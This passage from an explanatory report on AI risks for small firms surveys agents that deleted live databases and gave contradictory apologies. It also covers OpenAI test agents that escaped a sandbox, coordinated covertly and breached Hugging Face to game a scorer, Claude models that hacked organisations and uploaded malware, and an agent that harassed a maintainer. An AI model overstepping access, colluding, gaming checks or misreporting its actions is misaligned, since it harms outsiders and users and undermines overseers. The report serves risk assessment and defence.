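The agent also confesses to breaking a rule that, read literally, didn't cover the deletion. The rule, which it quotes at length, forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume at Railway is not a git command. One of the safeguards that Crane says failed may therefore never have applied, and a firm that rewrote its rules based on the confession could easily change the wrong one.

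In another case, an agent gave contradictory accounts of how a project folder was lost. Saw_Moe's post on Google's developer forum, *Claude deleted my one week work!*, quotes the agent first taking the blame for running the wrong command by accident, then saying that the command "went rogue". The accounts point to different faults, and only a record of what ran could show which is right.

### Other reported deletions

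The best-known earlier case happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

Another website owner lost a database in July 2026. SecurityLab (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the site's live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent ran a comparison tool that needs a disposable database, which it empties before it begins. The agent gave it the live database instead, and the tool reset all 22 tables. Unlike the PocketOS agent, this one used access that the owner had deliberately given it, and the deletion was a side effect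 of a command with another purpose. It also reported the damage before anyone asked. The site was a personal project, and the owner could restore most of the information from backups and other sources.

The evidence for two later cases is weaker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Two days later, Fadilpašić (2026) covered the same claim on the same site in *'I broke something'*. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a sports competition show.

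| Case | Who attributes the loss to an agent | What others say |
|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | The database's owner | Replit's chief executive acknowledged it |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The company's founder | Railway confirms the deletion and accepts that an agent sent the request |
| Website database, July 2026 | The owner, on Reddit | The published account rests on that post |
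| 48,218 files, September 2026 | A developer, on Reddit | The developer's post has since been deleted |
| Television edit, October 2026 | Unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet | The broadcaster TV4 blames "the human factor", not AI |

Only the Replit and PocketOS cases have support from a second party that was in a position to know what happened. The two Reddit stories may well be true, but outsiders can't check them. The television case shouldn't count as a rogue-agent incident on present evidence. Aftonbladet's sources and TV4 could both be partly right if a person had given an agent too much access, but TV4 says its investigation ruled out AI.

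In the Replit, PocketOS and Opus 5 cases, the agent had access to live data for work it could have done on a copy, and nothing outside the model stopped the destructive command. How much the owners recovered depended on what had survived elsewhere. The same was true in Sweden, regardless of who deleted the edit. The backup system failed, so the producers have to edit the whole season again from the raw footage, which survived.

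These stories can't show how often agents destroy data. Information Age mentions a February 2026 preprint in which researchers from several American universities gave agents access to files and email accounts, and saw some of them take destructive actions. This suggests the problem isn't confined to a few careless owners, but it doesn't give a rate for ordinary use. News coverage is also a poor guide, partly because the agents' apologies help make these cases newsworthy. An agent that deletes a folder and doesn't report it is much less likely to make the news, and its owner may not find out until they need the files.

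## AI agents that harmed outsiders during tests and on the open internet

PocketOS had chosen to use the agent that deleted its database, but agents have also harmed people and organisations that were not using them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and did not intend the attack. Anthropic then discovered that its own models had breached three organisations during similar tests. In a smaller case in February, outside any test, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer.

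### How a hacking test reached Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw. The model proves its success by submitting a secret string called a flag. The agents ran in a sandbox, an environment without direct internet access, but they could fetch software components from an internal store that was connected to the internet.

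Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and on 8 July some got onto the internet through the component store. They also found that they could leave each other messages there, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. All or nearly all ran on one of two models. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI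 had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The next morning it uploaded a dataset that exposed files on one of Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon agents were running commands there. Within 13 hours of the first command they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

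### Cheating a check that did not exist

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think that most were looking for information about how the automated scorer worked.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they inferred from the paper describing the benchmark that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route, so they looked to Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags, which would still have been cheating but required no break-in.

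The evidence for this motive is what the agents wrote before and during the attack, which is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's apology afterwards. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had written something that suggested an interest in the scorer, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or in other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records were for about 30%, so OpenAI's first explanation was more incomplete than wrong.

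The percentages are rough. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, classify them. They didn't have time to check its work in detail and say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

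Many agents recognised in writing that the attack was outside their task, but most joined in anyway. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. A search of about 1,300 records found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that had tried. An outsider shouldn't rely on an agent to report an attack by other agents.

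### The warnings, and how the two companies found each other

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents got out again on 8 July. The agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and around 26 May an internal team saw some of this, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run that was probing the internal network, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to stop. In early July the agents crashed the component store by overloading it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

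Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own, using a language model to sort security alerts, and shut the agents out on 13 July. Its investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to the technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an AI system was responsible but not whose system it was.

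The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after an alarm about damage to its own systems led investigators to a cache of stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them, so the companies were evidently investigating the same attack. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, rebuilt the affected servers and, by 25 July, had halted all work with the research model. It has since begun monitoring what agents write as they work, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

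### Three organisations breached during tests of Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found six runs, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems.

Claude could reach the internet without having to escape because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left access switched on, according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Willison (2026). Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise and got in by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. It targeted one company whose name happened to match a fictional one in the test. Most of the blame seems to lie with the people who set up the tests, but the incidents still fit the definition of a rogue agent, which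 doesn't require intent.

In another incident, Claude wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic's Claude breached 3 orgs, uploaded PyPI malware during tests* (2026) says the package ran on 15 real systems before the registry's automatic defences removed it. One victim was a security company that installed it, according to SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations*. Like the compromised release of Cline, the package reached its victims through a registry that programmers use every day.

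The coffee-machine firm could be harmed in the same way as these organisations, even if it doesn't use AI. If an evaluator invents a retailer with the same name and the firm's web shop has a weak administrator password, a model looking for the fictional shop could break into the real one.

### Pressure on people who maintain free software

An agent can harm an outsider without breaking into anything. In an incident report on its own hacking tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. These included pressure on an open-source maintainer, a person who looks after freely available code, often unpaid.

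AISI's ten runs in 122 is about 8%, while Anthropic's six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The two aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted unsanctioned actions of any kind and Anthropic counted breaches of real organisations. Neither figure measures how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

The February case involved matplotlib, a free and widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. A volunteer maintainer rejected code that an agent had submitted, and the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. Nobody was testing the agent's hacking ability, and it only needed to be able to submit code and publish a web page. Whether the agent was rogue depends on what the person running it had asked for. If that person ordered the post, the agent was a tool for harassment. Either way, the post names the maintainer publicly and he can't take it down himself.

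### Whether the tests say anything about office agents

There are good reasons not to generalise from the Hugging Face case to office assistants. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, set some of them impossible tasks and let many run for days alongside thousands of copies. The model behind most of the attack was never for sale. A vendor's support assistant, by contrast, answers emails about problems such as leaking machines and usually has its filters on.

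When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also tried a feature, recommended to customers of its coding agent Codex, that has a second model review risky actions before they run. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI checked.

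These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI, which has an interest in reassuring its customers. OpenAI also doesn't give the starting rate. If 10% of runs had originally attacked something, a hundredfold cut would leave one in 1,000, which is low for a single firm but not for a vendor with a million runs a day.

McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, sees both companies' incidents mainly as failures of containment and argues that the outcome still depends on familiar security basics. Much of the evidence supports him. The agents exploited weak passwords, credentials people had left in public, and an application that required no login. But they also exploited previously unknown flaws in commercial software, and basic precautions can't be relied on to stop such attacks.

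The strongest evidence that the behaviour could carry over comes from OpenAI's records of earlier training, which included some ordinary office tasks. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to Google Drive files it couldn't reach, so it tried to break through the component store to get them. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. The training process rewarded this agent for completing the task, which makes similar behaviour more likely, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the research model's training runs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) had failed as much as security had.

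These were still training exercises, without the protections of a finished product. They show that an obstacle in a harmless task can be enough to start the behaviour, but not how often that would happen in an office. The PocketOS deletion is closer to normal use, although the stray token in that case belonged to the agent's own user. An agent that finds a stranger's credentials, as OpenAI's did, could do similar damage to an outsider.

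Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. They mention reports of other companies' agents setting up improvised message boards. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to look into such causes after serious incidents, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". Lowenstein Sandler is more restrained, saying two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

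On this evidence, an ordinary AI office assistant is unlikely to mount anything like the attack on Hugging Face. It is more likely to get around an obstacle by using a login that isn't its user's, or to keep pestering someone who has said no.

### What is different for the victim

An outsider harmed by another firm's agent can't switch it off, read its log or complain to the vendor under a contract, as the firm using the agent could. The outsider didn't choose the model, set the permissions or agree to a test, and the developer holds the best record of what happened.

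| Case | Conditions | Who was harmed | How the victim found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hacking test, safeguards reduced, isolation failed | Hugging Face, and holders of accounts on other services | Hugging Face detected the attack itself by 13 July and learned the source on 20 July |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Hacking test, usual filters and monitoring off, internet left on by mistake | Three organisations | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July |
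| matplotlib, February 2026 | Agent at work on the open internet, no test | One volunteer | The agent published its attack |

Hugging Face was unusually well equipped, but when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the work because the attacker's commands looked the same whether a criminal or an investigator submitted them. Hugging Face switched to a freely downloadable model on its own machines. It advises others to have one ready, which isn't realistic for a firm of 12 people with no security staff.

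Smaller organisations may not notice when an AI agent breaches their systems. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't known about the breach, and that the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic might never have looked for them if OpenAI's agents hadn't attacked a company able to catch them. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day and sent the notices three days later. By then, about three months had passed since the earliest breach, and Anthropic managed to reach only two of the three organisations.

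The Hugging Face attack also affected people with much less prominent accounts. The agents found login details in public and used them to access four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read from the other two. The relay was an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services, so account holders may have to rely on those services to tell them.

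The remedies so far have been mostly technical. OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate, gave it access to models with stronger security abilities, and reported the software flaws to the company that makes the component store. OpenAI did not offer compensation in its statement of 21 July or in its technical report. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, and advised its users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. A small firm can take these steps without knowing whose agent was involved, but to recover its losses, it would have to identify the developer and make a claim without a contract to rely on.

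## How the three risks compare for a small organisation

Rogue agents have caused the best-documented damage so far, even though no attacker was involved. Indirect prompt injection has by far the most recorded attempts but few confirmed losses. The experimental evidence for data poisoning is strong, but nobody has publicly traced a small organisation's loss to it. The table compares the three risks for an organisation that rents its AI.

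| | Data poisoning | Indirect prompt injection | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the adversary needs | Some of the training data, or a model the organisation downloads | Anything the system reads, such as an email, web page or bug report | None, because there is no adversary |
| Documented attempts | Tay and Gmail's spam filter, years ago; Poison Fountain; possibly Pravda | About 12,000 planted instructions in half of one web archive, most of them not criminal; memory buttons from 31 companies; a site built to make agents pay | Does not apply |
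| Confirmed losses | None traced to a commercial language model | The unauthorised Cline release, probably | Deleted databases at PocketOS and SaaStr; break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations |
| Worst plausible damage | A coding agent that runs an attacker's commands when a trigger appears | Customer records or money sent to a stranger | Loss of live data and its backups together |
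| Chance of noticing | Very low until the trigger appears, and perhaps afterwards | Low, because the reply can look normal | High for a deletion, low for quiet misuse of a login |
| Ease of undoing | Easy to switch models, hard to know whether the new one is clean | Easy to delete an email, impossible to recall leaked data | Depends on backups the agent couldn't reach |
| Who can repair the fault | The model's developer | The vendor, for a flaw in the product; the organisation, for its own files and notes | The organisation or vendor, by cutting permissions |

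The row on confirmed losses partly reflects how easy each kind of harm is to notice. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, but a firm whose assistant had a backdoor might never connect a customer's complaint with the model's training. So the absence of confirmed losses from data poisoning is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Data poisoning is probably a smaller danger to a firm of 12 people than indirect prompt injection, because it is harder to aim at a particular firm. Someone who wants the firm's customer records can email instructions to its AI assistant today. A poisoner would have to plant text, wait for a developer to train a model on it and release the model, and hope that the firm's vendor rents that model. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants to affect many organisations and doesn't mind which.

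Some organisations reported data poisoning in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which seems to contradict the table. The study covered 600 organisations, all of which had had a data breach. About 13% said that a breach involved their AI, and of those, 17% reported prompt injection and 15% data poisoning, or about 13 and 12 organisations. The report names none of them, and the respondents classified their own incidents. "AI" here also includes models that companies trained themselves, which accounted for 26% of the AI incidents. The figures suggest that some companies believe attackers have poisoned their models, but provide little evidence about the rented chat models that small firms use.

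The worst outcomes are similar for all three risks, since each could end with a coding agent running a destructive command on a live system. The AI system's access therefore often matters more than the reason it misbehaved.

### What a small staff changes

In a large company, different people use the AI assistant, administer it and watch for security problems. In a small firm, the office manager may do all three. The UK science and technology department's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) asked to speak to whoever was most responsible for cyber security. In businesses with 10 to 49 employees, that was most often a general office manager (26%). Among businesses with fewer than 10, only 3% had someone in an IT role in charge of cyber security.

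Shared administrator accounts make a fault harder to trace. If three people log in to the web shop under one name, its records can't show which of them made a change, or whether an agent on someone's laptop made it. Shared accounts also give an agent more access to misuse, as the access token at PocketOS did. DSIT reports that 73% of businesses restrict administrator rights to particular users, so roughly a quarter don't or couldn't say whether they do.

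In the same survey, 88% of businesses kept some kind of backup, but a firm may not know whether its backups work. The survey's list of controls doesn't include testing a backup by restoring it. PocketOS had backups, but couldn't reach the recent ones when it needed them.

Small firms also have little influence over their suppliers. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT's interviewers that it had pointed out a security weakness in a new customer database, then adopted the product unchanged. A 12-person firm has even less power to demand logs, tighter permissions or compensation from an AI vendor. This may help explain why few small firms formally review their suppliers' risks, although a review can still help them choose between two products.

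Small organisations also have some advantages. One small business in the survey said that its only AI was a website chatbot so restricted that using it was "like talking to our website". Such a bot can give wrong answers, but it can't leak emails because it has no access to a mailbox. Limited use is common among larger firms too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on US Census Bureau data, finds that 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Small firms also rarely train models, which removes the easiest place for an outsider to insert poisoned examples.

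A small firm can also list its AI systems in an afternoon. A firm of 12 can ask every employee what they use, though it could still miss someone's personal subscription. Larger organisations can miss more, and in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security standards, 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about.

### AI use, precautions and incidents by size

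The UK survey covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. It excluded sole traders. In the survey, "micro" businesses have 1 to 9 employees and "small" businesses have 10 to 49. Both count as small organisations here.

| Share of UK businesses | Micro (1–9) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
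| Were victims of a cyber crime | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |
| Gave staff security training | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Reviewed the risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Had a continuity plan covering cyber security | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% |
| Had an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Had adopted some AI tools | Not stated | Not stated | 39% | 45% |

The top row looks more alarming than it is, because a fraudulent email counts as an attack even if nobody falls for it. Among businesses that identified a breach or attack, 51% had experienced only phishing (fraudulent messages or websites), and 19% reported a concrete outcome such as losing money or access to files.

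Among businesses of all sizes, 21% had adopted some AI tools. Since most businesses are small, the figure for micro and small businesses can't be far from that. Of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices to manage its risks and 31% had no plans to introduce any.

The survey groups charities by income instead of staff numbers. It found that 22% of charities with an income below £100,000 identified a breach or attack, compared with 57% of those with £500,000 or more. Income is only a rough guide to size, since a volunteer project can have many helpers and little money.

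In the United States, AI use also rises with firm size, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In spring 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with under 20% of those with four or fewer. Use had grown since December among firms with 20 or more employees, but not significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* (2026) charts the same survey up to August and shows a similar range, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest. Firms count as users if they used AI in any function during the previous two weeks, so a firm that drafts one advert with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agent issues refunds.

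None of these sources shows how often AI incidents happen to small organisations. The published UK results break down attacks by organisation size but have no category for attacks on AI systems. If a hijacked assistant leaked a file, the firm might report it as unauthorised access by an outsider, and it might not report a deletion by its own agent. IBM has categories for AI incidents, but it breaks down the organisations it studied by country and industry, not size.

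Vendors and industry groups have surveyed agent incidents specifically, but at large companies. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for controlling AI agents, reports that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance puts agent-related incidents at 65%. Both figures are far above the 13% in IBM's study, but IBM counted only incidents that led to a data breach, while Gravitee included suspected incidents. These percentages therefore can't be combined into a single rate, and applying any of them to a firm of 12 would be a guess.

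### Whether attackers ignore small firms or seek them out

Criminals attack even very small firms. In the UK, nearly a quarter of small businesses and a sixth of micro businesses were victims of cyber crime within a year, mostly through phishing.

The share of businesses reporting attacks rises with size, which doesn't support the claim that criminals single out small firms. DSIT warns that small firms may miss more attacks, which could explain part of the gap. But missed attacks at small businesses could explain the whole reported gap only if a third of the small businesses attacked had missed every attack in the year. The trend doesn't suggest growing interest in small firms either. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) reports that the share of small businesses that identified phishing fell from 49% in the 2023/2024 survey to 42% the following year. It is now 40%.

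These rates are per organisation, and rates per employee could differ. A company with 500 mailboxes has many more chances to receive a fraudulent email than a company with 12, yet it was only about one and a half times as likely to report an attack. The survey counts organisations that noticed at least one attack, so it can't show how rates per employee compare.

In the AI cases, victims usually weren't chosen for their size. The Cline release, the memory buttons and the payment trap could affect anyone who used the program or page involved. Small firms are therefore exposed because they use the same tools and websites as everyone else.

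Attackers will only write an email for a particular firm's AI assistant if they think the firm is worth the effort. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) argues that attacks become much cheaper when criminals can automate the research, writing and testing. If an attack that used to take a day's work costs a few pence, a 12-person firm becomes a reasonable target. The argument is plausible, but IBM sells security products, and the article offers no figures by company size to show that this has begun.

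### Where three popular figures come from

Small firms often meet the claim that 97% of companies lack proper access controls for AI. The figure comes from IBM's 2025 study of 600 organisations and applies only to the 13% that had suffered an AI-related breach, so it describes about 76 of about 78 organisations. IBM (2025) states this correctly in the headline of its press release, but people who repeat the figure often leave out the restriction. All 600 organisations were in the study because they had suffered a data breach, so even the full sample doesn't represent companies in general.

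The figure alone also doesn't show that weak controls caused the breaches, because that requires a comparison with organisations whose AI wasn't breached. The 2026 study allows a rough comparison. IBM reports that about one in five organisations had an AI-related breach and that 92% of those lacked proper access controls. Across the whole study, only 40% used access controls on AI models and data, so 60% did not. The gap between 92% and 60% suggests that controls help, but part of it may be hindsight, since a company whose AI has just been breached is likely to conclude that its controls weren't good enough.

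The second figure is an extra $670,000 per breach at organisations with a lot of "shadow AI" (AI that staff use without their employer's approval), compared with those that had little or none. IBM's statement that shadow AI "added USD 670,000 to the average breach price tag" can be misread as an increase over the overall average of $4.44 million. In the same report, breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, about $200,000 above the overall average. Neither difference proves that shadow AI caused the extra cost, because organisations that lose track of their software may also be slower to find a breach.

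Both amounts come from organisations whose breaches cost millions of dollars on average and exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records. A small online shop could hold 2,960 customer records, so IBM's cases have some relevance to it, but small firms report much lower costs. Among UK micro and small businesses whose worst breach or attack had a concrete outcome, DSIT found a median cost of £560, and 95% put the cost at £14,440 or less. Shadow AI still deserves attention because the share of security incidents involving it more than doubled in a year, to 43%, according to Cybersecurity Dive's (2026) report on IBM's latest study.

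The third figure is 1.5 million AI agents "at risk of going rogue". Gravitee estimated that large firms in the US and UK had deployed 3 million agents and found that 47% of them were neither actively monitored nor secured. That gives 1.41 million, which the company rounded up. Beauceron Security's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* says instead that more than half were unmonitored or unsecured.

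The figure of 1.5 million agents comes from a survey that measured supervision, not misbehaviour, and an agent can do harm under supervision, as OpenAI's did despite several alarms. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* states that the 750 respondents were technology executives at companies with at least 250 employees, so no small firm took part. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Gravitee's count had risen to 7,239,650 agents by June 2026, which is much more exact than the answers of 750 executives are likely to be.

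### Ranking one firm's risks

Suppose the coffee-machine firm now has four AI systems. Staff use a subscription chatbot with memory. An assistant reads the shared mailbox, looks up orders and sends replies. A freelance programmer runs a coding agent on a laptop that stores the login for the live web shop. A support bot answers customers from the manuals and from a page of tips that customers can edit. The firm rents every model and has trained none of them.

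| Rank | What could happen | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coding agent deletes the live shop's data | One command could destroy months of orders, and other companies have confirmed such losses |
| 2 | An email makes the mail assistant send order records to a stranger | Anyone can send the email, and nobody can recall the records |
| 3 | A compromised update to the coding tool steals the shop's password | The damage could be as bad as a deletion, but it depends on a supplier's failure and on the timing of the update |
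| 4 | The support bot recommends a fraudulent shop | It is easy to arrange, but each customer's loss is probably small |
| 5 | A planted note in the chat subscription's memory biases a purchase | The firm might overpay by a few hundred pounds a year |
| 6 | A backdoor in one of the rented models activates | The damage could be severe, but there is no confirmed case and the firm can do little about the model |

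This ranking is a judgement, and it depends heavily on what each system can access. If the freelancer's agent worked only on a copy of the shop and couldn't find the live password, the deletion would rank near the bottom. If the support bot could issue refunds, it would rank higher, because any website visitor can type to it.

The backdoor is last because the ranking is meant to help the firm decide where to spend its time, and the firm can't inspect a rented model. Limiting what its systems can reach would still give the firm some protection against a backdoor.

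### The probability at which a precaution pays for itself

A precaution pays for itself on average if its yearly cost is lower than the loss it prevents multiplied by the yearly probability of that loss. The break-even probability is therefore the yearly cost divided by the loss prevented. Suppose the firm keeps a nightly copy of the shop's database somewhere the coding agent can't reach, and pays the freelancer to test restoring it. The amounts in the table are assumptions for this example.

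| Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|
| Storage for the copy, per year | £180 |
| Testing, 8 hours a year at £40 | £320 |
| **Yearly cost** | **£500** |
| Deletion without the copy: 5 days of lost profit at £800, 120 hours of rebuilding orders at £25, and £1,000 in refunds | £8,000 |
| Deletion with the copy: 1 day of lost profit and 8 hours of work at £25 | £1,000 |
| **Loss prevented** | **£7,000** |

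The break-even probability is £500 ÷ £7,000, or about 7.1% a year. The copy is worth buying if the firm expects a deletion more than about once every 14 years.

The result depends mostly on the size of the loss. The assumed £8,000 is high for a small business but not extreme, since a tenth of the micro and small businesses in DSIT's data with a concrete outcome put the cost at £10,000 or more. If the copy always prevents seven-eighths of the loss, the break-even probability is 4.0% for a loss of £14,440 and 19% for one of £3,000. For a loss of £560, the median, the copy would cost slightly more than it saved even if the loss happened every year.

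Reported cyber attacks alone would probably not justify the copy. Of the businesses that identified a breach or attack, 2% said that organisational data was altered, destroyed or taken, and 1% lost files permanently. Even if no business reported both, applying those shares to the 46% of small businesses that identified a breach or attack gives an annual risk of only about 1.4%. The remaining 5.7 percentage points would have to come from causes the firm may not think of as cyber attacks, such as a mistake by the agent, the freelancer or the hosting company. An agent that works 250 days a year would account for all of that if it deleted the live data on about one working day in 4,000. Nobody has measured that rate, but the firm can judge whether it trusts the agent to delete the data less often than that.

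The calculation also treats one large, rare loss as equal to many small ones. That is reasonable for a firm that can absorb £8,000. If losing its orders would close the firm, £8,000 greatly understates the loss, and the copy is worth buying even if that loss is much less likely.

The same method works for the mail assistant. Suppose a member of staff approves every message that contains order records before it goes out. At 5 minutes a day for 250 working days and £24 an hour, this costs £500 a year. Assume that a leak would cost £5,000 and that the check would stop only 80% of leaks, because people sometimes approve messages without reading them. The check then pays for itself if the yearly probability of a leak is above £500 ÷ £4,000, or 12.5%.

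The firm may find it easier to think in terms of the number of malicious emails. If each has an independent 1% chance of working, 14 a year would raise the probability of a leak above 12.5%. It would take 27 at the rate for the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition (0.5%), and only two at the rate for the least resistant (8.5%). The surveys don't count such emails, so the firm has to guess how many to expect, but the model behind its assistant could matter more than the cost of the check.

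## Which precautions a small organisation can apply, and what they leave open

The most useful precautions for a small organisation limit how much damage an AI system can do, whatever makes it misbehave. The table lists six, roughly ordered by how much protection they give for their cost. The order and the costs are estimates for the coffee-machine firm, but a firm whose only AI answers email would start with separating reading from acting.

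| Precaution | Likely cost | A case it would have stopped or limited | A case it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access tokens | An hour or two per service | PocketOS, if its token had allowed only domain changes | EchoLeak, because Copilot used access the employee was meant to have |
| No agent in production systems | Setting up a copy and keeping it current | The website database that an agent emptied in July 2026 | PocketOS, whose agent was working in a test system |
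| Backups the agent can't reach, with a tested restore | About £500 a year, as estimated earlier | PocketOS, which would have lost a day of bookings at most | The Hugging Face break-in, because a backup can't recall stolen data |
| Separating outside content from the power to send, pay or delete | Some staff time every day | The injected bug report at Cline | PocketOS, where no outsider's text was involved |
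| Delayed updates | A few minutes | The unauthorised Cline release, on users' computers | ShadowLeak, a flaw on OpenAI's own servers |
| Control over who edits the documents a bot reads | Someone to check changes | The false passages in the PoisonedRAG experiment | Pravda pages that a chatbot finds on the open web |

### Keeping agents away from live systems

The freelance programmer can begin by searching her laptop for stored passwords and access tokens. She should delete those she no longer needs and replace the rest with tokens limited to one task each. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task and destination. A small firm can't build a system to issue such credentials, but it can choose the shortest expiry date and the fewest permissions that a service offers. If a service offers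 only tokens with full access, she should keep them off any machine that runs an agent.

To keep an agent out of production, the programmer can give it a copy of the shop to work on. She tests the agent's changes there and publishes them herself. This takes her extra time, and she has to remove customers' details from the copy or protect them as carefully as the originals. The precaution fails if the agent finds a way into the live shop, as PocketOS's agent did with a stray token.

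The backup needs a separate login that the agent's machine doesn't store. Someone also has to practise restoring it, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

Backups cover only the firm's own data. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which runs Australia's cyber security centre, cited an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it couldn't reverse the removal. No backup on the user's side would have restored that customer's place.

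The programmer can delay updates with one setting in her package manager, and override it for urgent security fixes. Controlling the support bot's documents takes a little more work. The firm should limit who can edit them and keep a history of changes, so that staff can see when a bank account number changed and restore the old one.

### The rule against combining three abilities

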